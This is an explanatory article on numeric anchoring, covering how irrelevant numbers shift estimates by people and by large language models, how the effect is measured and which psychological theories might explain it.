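# Why irrelevant numbers in a prompt shift a language model's estimates

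## What numeric anchoring is and how it is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number that comes before it, called the anchor. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, and large language models show it as well. A model's numerical answer tends to rise when a high number precedes the question and fall when a low one does. This can happen even when the anchor has nothing to do with the question.

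*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration, in which people estimated percentages such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. Before each question, a wheel of fortune was spun in front of them to produce a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether that number was higher or lower than the true percentage, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate of the African share was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

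A spin of a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so the number should not have affected people's estimates. Researchers still disagree about why such numbers do. People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Comparing the quantity with the anchor may bring to mind facts that fit the anchor. The number may simply still be in mind when people answer, or they may take it for a hint. Each of these explanations has a counterpart for language models, and whether an experiment can distinguish them depends a good deal on how it presents the anchor and what it counts as an effect.

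### Comparative and incidental anchors

In Tversky and Kahneman's task, people first judge whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number, then estimate the quantity. A number introduced through such a comparison is called a comparative anchor. The comparison makes people consider the number, at least briefly, as a possible answer.

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether anchoring would occur when people were not asked to compare the number with the quantity they were estimating. They pointed out that people outside the laboratory rarely compare an arbitrary number with an unrelated quantity, but often have a stray number in mind, such as a street address they have just written down. In their first study, 116 students took part in a mock quiz, and those in the anchoring conditions drew a slip of paper that always read 1,930.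 Some compared 1,930 with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others compared it with the number of physicians and surgeons in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of countries. The students who had drawn 1,930 gave higher estimates than a control group who had drawn no number.

An incidental anchor is a number that the prompt mentions without asking for any comparison. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that failed replications have cast doubt on whether incidental presentation is enough to shift people's estimates.

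The OpAQ dataset pools 88,914 estimates that 21,359 people gave to 412 questions in 96 studies. Each row holds one person's estimate after one anchor. The dataset also records whether a comparative question came before the estimate and where the anchor came from. The anchor might be openly random (like the last digits of a phone number), a figure given without explanation, or a figure with some bearing on the target. It might also come from the participant's own memory, as when someone guessing the boiling point of water on Mount Everest starts from 100°C. The dataset includes true values for 355 of the questions, which makes it convenient for testing models.

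Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) built the SynAnchors dataset specifically for language models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. It contains 60 questions with comparative anchors and 40 with incidental ones. Human annotators wrote a few seed questions, DeepSeek-R1 generated more in the same style, and the annotators removed those that they could not check or that models had probably memorized. Not every question has a factual answer. One asks how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket, and its "true value" of $15.50 can only be a typical price.

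One comparative question in the set is about how much water commercial avocado growing uses worldwide in a year, in billions of cubic metres. The true value is 6.9. In the low condition, the prompt adds, "Is it higher or lower than 3.65 billion cubic meters?" In the high condition, the anchor is 10.85. The model must reply with only "Higher" or "Lower". It is then given the question again without the anchor and answers with a number.

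The incidental prompts have one step. The sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114." comes right before the question "What is the weight of a pelican (kg)?", and the control prompt contains only the question. In another item, the anchor is the number of notifications on a phone, 514, and the question is how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (15).

These two formats differ in more than relevance, because in the comparative task the model's own "Higher" or "Lower" is still in the conversation when it gives its estimate. A model that has replied "Higher" to 10.85 would contradict itself by answering 7, so some of the shift in this format could come from consistency with the earlier reply instead of from the number.

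### How a language model produces a number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. Depending on the model, "114" is one token or three. From the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An anchor that added 1 to the middle logit would raise that token's probability from about 0.24 to 0.47.

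Software usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different numbers on different runs. Researchers deal with this either by collecting many answers (Huang and colleagues asked most models each question 100 times per condition) or by reading the probabilities directly.

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers to produce logits. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that appears repeatedly in work on anchoring, has 32 layers. At every layer, the model has an internal state for each token position, which is a list of numbers. Each layer updates these states in two ways. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head gives every earlier position a weight and brings over a mixture of what those positions hold. Feed-forward layers, also called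 MLPs, process each position separately. "Early" and "late" refer to a layer's depth in the stack, and the late layers are nearest to the output.

The 114 in the slot-machine sentence can therefore affect the model's estimate of the pelican's weight only through attention, since nothing else moves information from one position to another. Every explanation of anchoring in these models must involve attention, so evidence that attention heads take part is not evidence for copying in particular. Testing for copying requires finding out whether the heads carry the number itself or something the model has computed from it.

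Models also differ in training. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been further trained to follow instructions and answer questions. Some small models are distilled, meaning they were trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out their working before they answer. This working becomes part of the text from which the model computes its final number, so both the working and the anchor can influence that number.

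### The anchoring index

The usual measure for comparative anchors goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. Their procedure begins with a calibration group, who estimate each quantity without any anchor. The experimenters take the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for everybody else. The anchoring index is then

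anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36.

Anchors can shift estimates even when they are obviously wrong. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, asked some students whether Gandhi had lived to be older or younger than 140, and others whether he had lived to be older or younger than 9. Both groups then estimated his age at death. The mean estimates were 66.7 after 140 and 50.1 after 9, a gap of 16.6 years. The anchors are 131 years apart, so the index (with means in place of medians) is 16.6 ÷ 131, or about 0.13.

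Nearly 17 years is a large error about a famous man's lifespan, and the index is only 0.13 mainly because the anchors are so far apart. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) studied how the index depends on this spacing, using a mobile forecasting game whose hints gave players, for example, the longest or the shortest recent duration of a flight. The gap between the two groups' forecasts grew as the hints moved apart, but then levelled off. Past that point, a wider spacing can only lower the index. The players' average index was 0.61, but their hints were accurate and relevant, so the difference is not good evidence that they were five times as suggestible as Strack and Mussweiler's students.

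Cut-offs have the same problem. Huang and colleagues count a comparative question as anchored if the difference between the high and low conditions is statistically significant and the index exceeds 0.4, the bottom of the range they consider typical of people (0.4 to 0.6). Neither the Gandhi question nor the wheel of fortune would count as anchored by that standard.

Another weakness is that the index needs no control condition, so it does not show how much each anchor shifted the estimates. For a milder version of the Gandhi question, Strack and Mussweiler used anchors of 64 and 79, about one standard deviation either side of the average guess of people who saw no anchor. That average must therefore have been near 71 or 72. The students who had considered 140 guessed lower than that, at 66.7. On these figures the low anchor accounts for the whole gap between the two groups, which the index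 of 0.13 does not show.

OpAQ includes a score that treats each anchor separately. It is the distance from the anchor to the estimate, divided by the distance from the anchor to the true value. A score of 0 means that the estimate equals the anchor, and 1 means that it equals the true value. Gandhi died at 78, so the average guess of his age at death scores 41.1 ÷ 69, or 0.60, after the anchor of 9, and 73.3 ÷ 62, or 1.18, after the anchor of 140. The score mixes the effect of the anchor with errors people would have made without an anchor. For example, people who would have guessed 67 anyway, and still do, score above 1 when the anchor is 140 and below 1 when it is 9.

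Because the index uses medians, it can misrepresent how often a language model copies the anchor. Suppose a model answers 7 to the avocado question unless it copies the anchor outright. If it copies in 40 runs out of 100, the median is 7 after either anchor and the index is 0. If it copies in 60, the medians are the anchors themselves, 10.85 and 3.65, and the index is 1. Averaging over many questions can also hide how the model responds. A mean index of 0.4 could come from a moderate pull on every question, or from complete adoption on four questions in ten and no effect on the rest. A moderate pull looks like a compromise between the anchor and the model's knowledge, while complete adoption looks like copying, so the distribution of answers is better evidence of the cause than the average.

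SynAnchors adds two complications. First, Huang and colleagues place the anchors around the true value, between half and twice its size, whereas Jacowitz and Kahneman placed theirs around people's unaided guesses. If a model would answer 50 to the avocado question without an anchor, both anchors are below its estimate, including the one labeled "high". Second, Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of the index. Some models gave lower answers after the high anchor than after the low one on a few questions, and they dropped the minus sign so that these cases would not distort the overall intensity. But a negative index means that the answers moved away from the anchors. Indexes of −0.4 and +0.4 should average to 0, but they average to 0.4 when the signs are dropped. Even random scatter between the two conditions can then only raise the score.

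### Relative error

The incidental questions in SynAnchors come with one anchor each, so there is no high-low pair from which to compute an index. Huang and colleagues pair each answer given with the anchor with one given without it, and calculate

relative error = average of |answer with anchor − answer without anchor| ÷ |answer without anchor|.

They count a question as anchored if the difference is significant and the relative error is above 0.2.

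This formula measures how far an estimate moves, but not whether it moves toward the anchor. If a model estimates the pelican's weight at 10 kg in the control prompt and 12 kg after the slot machine stops on 114, the relative error is 0.2. If the second estimate is 8 kg, the relative error is also 0.2, although the answer has moved away from 114. The measure therefore includes shifts with any cause, including confusion that an odd sentence about a slot machine may create.

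Random variation also adds to the relative error. If a model answers 8 kg half the time and 12 kg the other half, with or without the anchor, pairing its answers at random gives an average relative error of about 0.21. That is just over the cut-off, even though the anchor has no influence on the model. The significance test should keep most such questions from being counted as anchored, but it doesn't correct the average relative error that Huang and colleagues report for each model. That average is better read as a measure of how unstable the answers are.

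Huang and colleagues cap extreme values of both measures at 1.0 so that a few of them don't dominate the averages. A model that always copied 114 as its answer for a 10 kg pelican would have a relative error of 10.4, but the cap would reduce this to 1.0, the same as for a model whose answers had only doubled.

The two cut-offs also correspond to effects of different sizes. For the avocados, an index of 0.4 means a gap of 2.9 billion cubic metres between the conditions, or 42% of the true value. For the pelican, a relative error of 0.2 means a change of 2 kg, which is 2% of the way from 10 to 114. Huang and colleagues find that incidental anchors affect fewer questions than comparative ones in most models, but this may partly reflect the difference in cut-offs.

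### Shifts in probability

Researchers can also measure anchoring from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, instead of collecting its answers. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) put the slot-machine sentence before 50 questions from OpAQ and computed how likely six Llama and Qwen models were to give each of nine fixed answers. For the Gandhi question, the slot machine stops on 64 or 79, and the candidate ages are 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79. Candidates with more tokens would be at a disadvantage, so Owusu and Feldman average the log-probability over each candidate's tokens, then use a softmax to turn the nine scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

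Two measures can be computed from such a list. The expected value is the average of the candidates, weighted by probability, and the expected-value shift is the change the anchor causes in it. Owusu and Feldman express this shift as a percentage of the control value and count movement towards the anchor as positive. Their main measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others, and it ranges from 0 if nothing has changed to 1 if the two distributions have no answer in common.

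A made-up example with four candidate ages shows how the two behave. Let the anchor be 79.

| Condition | 64 | 69 | 74 | 79 | Expected value | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 70.5 | – |
| Model A, after 79 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| Model B, after 79 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| Model C, after 79 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 69.5 | 0.1 |

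Model C has moved away from the anchor, but its total variation distance is the same as the others' because this measure, like relative error, has no sign. The expected value distinguishes Model C from the others. However, an anchor that sent equal amounts of probability to both ends of the list could leave the expected value unchanged.

Owusu and Feldman used the signed shift to check their main measure. Across all six models, the expected value moved towards the anchor in 82.5% of cases. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model with low anchors, it did so in 50% of cases, no better than chance, and they acknowledge that total variation distance may reflect general instability in such cases.

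Models A and B have the same expected value and the same total variation distance, so neither measure can distinguish them. In model A, probability has moved from 64 to 74 while the anchor is no more likely than before, which looks like a revised belief about Gandhi's age. In model B, the anchor's probability has doubled at the expense of 69, which looks like a preference for the number 79. This ambiguity can arise whenever the anchor is one of the candidates, as both anchors are in the Gandhi example. They are also at the two ends of the list there, so a general move upwards and a preference for 79 both raise the average. Telling them apart would require reporting the anchor's probability separately or removing the anchor from the list.

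*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of answers that omits the anchor. Its test casts the model as a manager allocating part of a budget, asks whether it intends to allocate more than, say, 87%, and then offers eleven options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The model cannot answer 87%, but it can choose 90%, the nearest option, so a tendency to repeat the number would still partly show in the results. Any fixed list also limits how far an anchor can move the answer. With candidates between 64 and 79, no anchor can push the expected value outside that range. Owusu and Feldman note that their results may not carry over to open-ended questions, where a model can give an answer that isn't on a list.

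## Insufficient adjustment from the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman explained the wheel-of-fortune result as a failure to adjust far enough. On this account, people start from the number on the wheel, move in the right direction, and stop at the first value that seems plausible. That value is at the edge of the plausible range closest to the anchor, so their estimates remain too close to the anchor.

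The account is most convincing when the starting point comes from people's own arithmetic. Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* describes another of Tversky and Kahneman's demonstrations, in which students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, and the correct answer is 40,320. Five seconds is enough for a few multiplications, and the first four numbers give 1,680 in descending order but only 24 in ascending order. Students who got that far would have known that the answer was larger, and the medians suggest that they adjusted upward, but by far too little. The experimenters hadn't given them 1,680 or 24, so the students can't have taken either number as a hint.

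Jacowitz and Kahneman found that people are easier to anchor when they are unsure of the answer, which insufficient adjustment also explains. Suppose two people are estimating the year in which George Washington became president of the United States (1789), and both start from 1776. One considers any year from 1785 to 1793 plausible, and the other any year from 1778 to 1800. Both ranges are centred on the correct year, but the first person stops at 1785 and the second at 1778.

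### Self-generated and supplied anchors

The Washington question is a standard example from the work of the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) describes how people may recall that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776, infer that Washington took office later, and try 1777, 1779 and so on. Here 1776 is a self-generated anchor, because the person answering thinks of it unprompted and already knows that it is too early.

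Epley and Gilovich argued that people adjust from anchors like this but not from anchors that an experimenter supplies. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they had people describe how they reached their estimates, and people described adjusting only when they had generated the anchor themselves. In two further experiments, participants answered while nodding or shaking their heads. Nodding inclines people to accept a value and shaking inclines them to reject it, so if people adjust by testing one value after another, those who are nodding should stop sooner. Participants who nodded did give answers closer to the anchor, but only when the anchor was self-generated.

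If adjustment takes effort, people should adjust less when they are less able or willing to make that effort. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich report that people stop at a plausible value unless they are both able and willing to look for a better one. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues review these experiments in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017). They report that people adjusted less under time pressure, after drinking alcohol, or while a second task occupied their attention, and adjusted more when paid for accuracy. But in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), Epley and Gilovich found that neither payment nor a warning about anchoring changed people's responses to supplied anchors. Many psychologists concluded that supplied anchors work by a mechanism other than adjustment.

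Simmons and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. People often don't know which way to adjust from a supplied anchor. Suppose someone has considered whether a buffalo has more than 500,000 hairs, and guesses 520,000. An offer of money gives them a reason to think again, but not to go higher, because 520,000 may already be too high. If the anchor had been 10 hairs, the direction would have been obvious. In the experiments, payment widened the gap between anchor and estimate only when people were certain of the direction, whether the anchor was supplied or self-generated. The failure of incentives in earlier studies is therefore weak evidence that people don't adjust from supplied anchors.

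The findings about effort have not replicated well. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated three of the experiments behind Epley and Gilovich's distinction, with 657 participants. They found robust anchoring, but neither cognitive load nor forewarning changed its size for either kind of anchor. These replications did not test payment, so they do not contradict the results of Simmons and colleagues.

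### Why stopping early can be rational

Epley and Gilovich did not specify how large each adjustment is or how many adjustments people make. Lieder and colleagues derived both by assuming that people balance the seriousness of an error against the effort of further thought, a balance they call resource-rational.

In their model, a person can compare the plausibility of two values but cannot directly produce the best one. The person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change. The person always adopts a more plausible value, and adopts a less plausible one with a probability equal to its plausibility divided by that of the current value. For example, if 85 is half as plausible as 80, a person at 80 who considers 85 moves there half the time. This procedure is a standard statistical method for drawing samples from a probability distribution. After enough steps, the values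 depend only on the person's beliefs and no longer on the anchor.

Any one sequence wanders, sometimes in the wrong direction, but the average moves steadily away from the anchor. Lieder and colleagues approximate it as

average estimate after t steps = a × rᵗ + x × (1 − rᵗ),

where a is the anchor, x is the estimate the person would reach without one, and r is the share of the remaining gap left after each step. Suppose the anchor is 100, the unanchored estimate is 40, and each step leaves 80% of the gap.

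| Steps | Average estimate | Remaining bias | Reduction from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | – |
| 1 | 88 | 48 | 12 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 38.4 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 70.7 | 30.7 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 64.6 | 24.6 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 59.7 | 19.7 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 55.7 | 15.7 | 3.9 |

Each step takes as long as the one before but removes less bias. If the time for one step is worth as much to the person as 4.5 units of error, the best policy is to stop after the fifth step, at an average of 59.7, although continuing would bring the estimate closer to 40. If errors matter twice as much, the person should take eight steps, which bring the average down to about 50. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) had already found in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* that such a process can support reasonably accurate decisions long before its starting point stops influencing it.

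The equation also gives the anchoring index. With the same number of steps from an anchor of 10, the average estimate is 30.2. The two estimates differ by 29.5 and the anchors by 90, so the index is 0.33, which is 0.8⁵. A single step that leaves 33% of the gap would give the same index. The index therefore measures how much adjustment is missing but doesn't distinguish many small steps from one large one. The equation implies that the index stays the same however far apart the anchors are, whereas Yasseri and Reher found that the difference between estimates levels off. The equation could fit their result only if people took more or larger steps from remote anchors than from near ones.

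If people trade accuracy against time in this way, they should adjust less when slowness is penalized heavily and more when errors are. In a companion article, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, with both supplied and self-generated anchors. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, object that the task differed so much from ordinary anchoring tasks that it is hard to tell whether the effect was anchoring. They found no effect of time pressure in any of their four preregistered studies, which had 898 participants in total.

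Some of these four null results are weaker evidence than others. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing anchors of half or twice the true length. Some of them had about two minutes for all 30 rivers, and they took a median of 124 seconds, compared with 266 for the others. Most people with the limit answered only 12 to 17 questions, while nearly everyone else answered all 30. Both groups therefore spent about nine seconds per river, so the limit may not have reduced the thought people gave to each one. In two other studies, which used a visual scale and a two-way choice, anchoring was weak or absent. The remaining study is stronger evidence. It put a time limit on each of a set of classic questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman, and it found anchoring but no effect of time. All four studies used supplied anchors, so they don't test adjustment from an anchor like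 1776.

### Adjustment across layers

The slot-machine and "higher or lower" prompts that researchers give to language models also supply the anchor, and the evidence that people adjust is weaker when the anchor is supplied. Applying the account to a model requires specifying what the successive estimates would be. They could be internal states in successive layers during a single forward pass (one run through the model's layers to produce one token), or numbers in the model's written working, known as its chain of thought.

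Suppose a model answers the pelican question with 10 kg without an anchor, and with 15 kg after the sentence about a slot machine stopping on 114. If it adjusts from the anchor across layers, an early layer should favour answers near 114 and later layers should favour lower ones, perhaps 60 and then 30. The model then answers 15 because no layers remain for further adjustment. If the predictions instead begin near 10 and rise to 15, the anchor has raised an existing estimate rather than served as the starting point. Both sequences end at 15, so only the intermediate predictions can distinguish them.

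Researchers can look for such predictions with a technique called the logit lens, which takes the internal state after an early layer and applies the step that normally turns the final state into logits. An early state may not yet be in a form that this step can decode, and the resulting number then means little. In a model that writes one digit at a time, a prediction of "1" could be the start of 10, 15 or 114. A convincing test would use single-token numbers and compare the predictions at each layer with a high anchor, a low anchor and no anchor.

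No published study appears to have read numerical predictions out of successive layers under anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) come closest in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They turned 100 OpAQ questions into multiple-choice questions with nine lettered options and put the slot-machine sentence before each one. They then estimated how much the connections from each layer contribute to the final difference between the logits for the correct option and the anchor's option. This locates the layers that matter for the final answer, but not what the model would have answered at each layer. A layer could matter because it moves the estimate away from 114 or toward it.

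Other studies of models' internals leave the same gap. Huang and colleagues trace the effect to early layers by activation patching, which replaces internal states from one run with those from another. An early effect could mean that the model starts its estimate at the anchor, or only that it processes the anchor early. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measures how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answers' probabilities but doesn't examine layers.

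Even if the layers do produce a series of estimates, the rational explanation for stopping early does not directly apply to language models. Owusu and Feldman suggest, as one possible interpretation, that anchoring in models reflects a trade-off between uncertainty and computation like the one Lieder and colleagues describe. But a model passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard, so a model that answers at once cannot use extra layers when its estimate is uncertain. In the equation, t is fixed, and only r, the share of the gap that each step leaves, could vary from question to question.

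### Adjustment across written steps

A chain of thought has no such fixed length, and anyone can read it. A model that adjusts its estimate there should mention the anchor as a candidate answer, reject it, try values farther and farther away, and stop at the first acceptable one. It might write that 114 kg is too heavy for a bird, that 50 kg still seems too heavy, and that 20 kg is possible. Cutting the reasoning short should leave the answer closer to 114 kg. Making the model continue should bring it closer to 10 kg, though each further step should move it less.

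The findings of Simmons and colleagues suggest that longer working should reduce anchoring most when the anchor is obviously too high or too low, as 114 kg is for a pelican. When the anchor is close to plausible values, the model has no clear direction to adjust in, so further working could move the estimate either way.

Huang and colleagues find that reasoning models are less anchored than the other models they tested, and relate this to a theory of human thought in which slow, deliberate correction follows a fast first judgement. This is consistent with adjustment, but a model could reach the same result without adjusting. For example, it might recall the weight of a goose, work out that a pelican is somewhat heavier and answer 10 kg, without ever starting from the anchor of 114. To tell the two apart, we need to check whether the numbers in the model's working start at the anchor and move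 away from it.

### Can a model adjust without writing anything?

The main objection to the adjustment account is that models show anchoring even when they answer in a single token. Epley and Gilovich describe people who try a value, find it implausible and try another. A model that replies "15" has written no earlier value to test and reject.

If adjustment required written steps, a model that writes none would be at step 0 in Lieder and colleagues' equation and would repeat the anchor, giving an index of 1. Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to give only the necessary information and no full sentences. Its average index on comparative questions was 0.34, so something other than written working must have kept most of its answers from matching the anchors. Either the model adjusts within the forward pass or it combines the anchor with its knowledge in some other way.

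Defenders of the account can reply that a model's layers may refine an estimate step by step, since the mathematics does not require the steps to be conscious or written down. Lieder and colleagues point out that many methods that repeatedly improve an answer have diminishing returns, including gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks.

So far this reply rests on argument alone. A model forms every answer over many layers, whatever causes anchoring, so gradual processing by itself is not evidence of adjustment. The early states would have to favour the anchor as an answer, and the later states would have to favour values farther from it. Layers also differ from the steps in Lieder and colleagues' model, which repeats one operation. Each layer has its own learned weights and may do a different job, such as retrieving facts about pelicans or choosing the format of the answer,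 so there is no obvious reason for layers to remove equal shares of the gap. If the prediction stayed at 114 for 20 layers and then dropped to 15 in one, the model would have started at the anchor but replaced one answer with another instead of adjusting in steps.

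## Selective recall of facts that fit the anchor

Plausible anchors influence people's estimates, even though people who adjust from an anchor until they reach a plausible value would have nothing to adjust. Strack and Mussweiler cite an experiment on a house listed at $74,900, in which anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates of its value, although any of these prices would have been reasonable. They proposed that such an anchor changes what people recall about the thing they are estimating, a view psychologists call selective accessibility.

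### From the comparison to the estimate

Suppose someone is asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles. Strack and Mussweiler argue that people answer by testing whether the river could be 3,000 miles long, looking for facts that fit that length. Someone might picture the river running from the northern border of the United States to the southern. If the anchor were 200 miles, they might think only of the river crossing Louisiana. When they then estimate the length, what they pictured during the comparison comes to mind more easily than other knowledge, so the estimate ends up closer to the anchor.

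On this account, the number itself no longer affects the estimate once the comparison is over. A person who forgot the 3,000 but still had the map of the United States in mind should give much the same estimate.

The account applies only when the comparison takes some thought. Someone who believes the Mississippi is exactly 2,350 miles long can use that figure for both questions, so the anchor should have no effect. To reject an anchor of 25,000 miles, people only need to know that no river is that long, so they recall little about the Mississippi. Strack and Mussweiler suggest that people may adjust from such an anchor to the edge of the plausible range, and perhaps then test whether that value could be right.

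Incidental anchors are harder to explain by selective accessibility, because nobody asks people to compare them with the answer. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack add an earlier stage to the account in *Anchoring effect*. They propose that people who have little idea of the answer look for something to compare it with, and may pick a number that happens to be in mind. With this addition, an effect of an incidental number no longer counts against selective accessibility, but it supports the account only if there is separate evidence that people made the comparison.

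### The Brandenburg Gate

Strack and Mussweiler tested whether an anchor's effect depends only on the number or also on what people compare it with. Half of their 32 students answered questions about the Brandenburg Gate. They judged whether its height or its width was more or less than an anchor of either 150 m or 25 m, then estimated one of the two dimensions. The other half did the same for the height or length of Cologne Cathedral, with anchors of 320 m and 60 m. The researchers told all the students that the anchors were random.

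| Estimate | Mean after high anchor | Mean after low anchor | Anchoring index (from means) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, same dimension as the comparison | 82.5 m | 30.0 m | 0.42 |
| Gate, other dimension | 45.0 m | 32.3 m | 0.10 |
| Cathedral, same dimension as the comparison | 272.5 m | 88.8 m | 0.71 |
| Cathedral, other dimension | 105.5 m | 101.3 m | 0.02 |

The anchors had much less effect on estimates of the other dimension. Strack and Mussweiler explain that facts about the gate's height are of little use for judging its width. The number 150 should have been equally fresh in both groups' minds, so a tendency to repeat recent numbers can't explain the difference by itself.

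Each mean in the table comes from only four students, and other explanations remain possible. Students may have taken 150 m as a hint about height despite the instructions. They may also have remembered 150 as a number about height, so that it came back to them when they were asked about height but not width. Something similar could happen in a language model, whose attention heads weight earlier positions partly by their content. That would produce the same pattern without any recall of facts about the gate.

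### What comes to mind after a comparison

Estimates alone don't show what people recalled while making them. Mussweiler and Strack (2000) measured this more directly, in an experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues describe. Participants judged whether the average price of a German car was higher or lower than an anchor of either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. They then saw strings of letters and decided whether each one was a word, which people do faster when related ideas are already active. Participants recognised words associated with expensive cars, such as Mercedes and BMW, faster after the 40,000 anchor, and words associated with cheaper cars, such as VW, faster after the 20,000 anchor.

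Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that a high price brings expensive brands to mind by simple association, without anyone testing whether the average car costs that much. When people compared their own general knowledge with a high standard, evidence that they were knowledgeable became easier for them to access. Knowledge about someone close to them did not, although simple association with high scores should have made both easier to access.

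FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, this paper's entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt, by Harris and colleagues in 2019, and records it as failed. The entry does not specify which of the paper's experiments they repeated, so the failure may not apply to the car prices.

*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* reports a simpler test. After comparing a target with an anchor, people gave an example from the target's category. If the comparison brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, higher anchors should lead to examples with higher values. The examples did not shift toward the anchor, so the test does not support the idea that the anchor selects what people recall. People whose examples had higher values did give higher estimates, which supports the idea that people base estimates on what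 they recall. But this could also be because someone who believes that bridges are long will both name a long one and estimate high.

Response times give the account some indirect support. Strack and Mussweiler timed 67 students on questions with plausible and implausible anchors. A typical estimate, converted from the logarithms in their results, took about 4.4 seconds after a plausible anchor and 6.6 seconds after an implausible one. The comparisons took longer with plausible anchors, at about 7.2 seconds versus 6.5. This pattern would be expected if people recalled useful facts while considering a plausible anchor and then had them ready for the estimate. But the implausible anchors shifted estimates at least as much as the plausible ones, so selective recall during the comparison can't fully explain an effect like that of 140 on guesses of Gandhi's age.

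The account better explains a result about temperatures. Bahník and Strack, in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, had people compare New York City's average annual temperature with 102°F or −4°F. People who considered 102°F gave higher estimates of the average winter temperature, but not the average summer temperature, than people who made no comparison. Considering −4°F lowered estimates for summer but not for winter.

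Selective recall can explain this pattern. An anchor of 102°F brings hot days to mind. Someone estimating the summer temperature would think of hot days anyway, so the comparison adds little. Someone estimating the winter temperature thinks of hot days as well as cold ones, which raises the estimate. If people had started from 102 or simply kept the number in mind, their summer estimates should have risen too. Selective recall also fits the finding by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer that listing reasons against an anchor weakens its effect.

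### Numeric priming

A simpler theory, numeric priming, doesn't involve recalling facts. It holds that the anchor stays in mind, so that number, or one like it, is more likely to come up as an answer. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which some people copied five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579, and others copied five pages of words. Everyone then estimated how many students at the University of Virginia would get cancer in the next 40 years. Those who had copied the numbers gave higher estimates, although nobody had asked them to compare the numbers with anything.

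Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, notes that studies supporting numeric priming have tended not to replicate. Mussweiler and colleagues add that people come across arbitrary numbers all day, which should quickly wipe out the influence of any one of them, yet anchoring effects have lasted a week. These objections are weaker for language models, because a model can attend directly to a number at the start of a long prompt.

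Changing the units can separate a number from its meaning. A distance of 7300 m is the same as 7.3 km, so both should bring the same facts to mind. But Wong and Kwong (2000) found in *Is 7300 m Equal to 7.3 km?* that people gave higher estimates after 7300 m. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, Wong and Kwong even proposed that people keep only the absolute value of an anchor in memory, so that −50°C acts as 50.

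If that is right, it undermines an experiment that Strack and Mussweiler offered as evidence against numeric priming. Students compared the mean winter temperature in the Antarctic with −20°C or −50°C. Some then estimated that temperature, and their averages showed the usual anchoring effect, at −38.8°C after −20°C and −51.5°C after −50°C. Others estimated the winter temperature in Hawaii instead, and their average was higher after −50°C (23.3°C) than after −20°C (22.3°C). Strack and Mussweiler attribute this reversal to contrast, because Hawaii seems warmer beside a colder Antarctic. But without the minus signs, 50 is a larger number than 20, so it would also raise the estimate for Hawaii.

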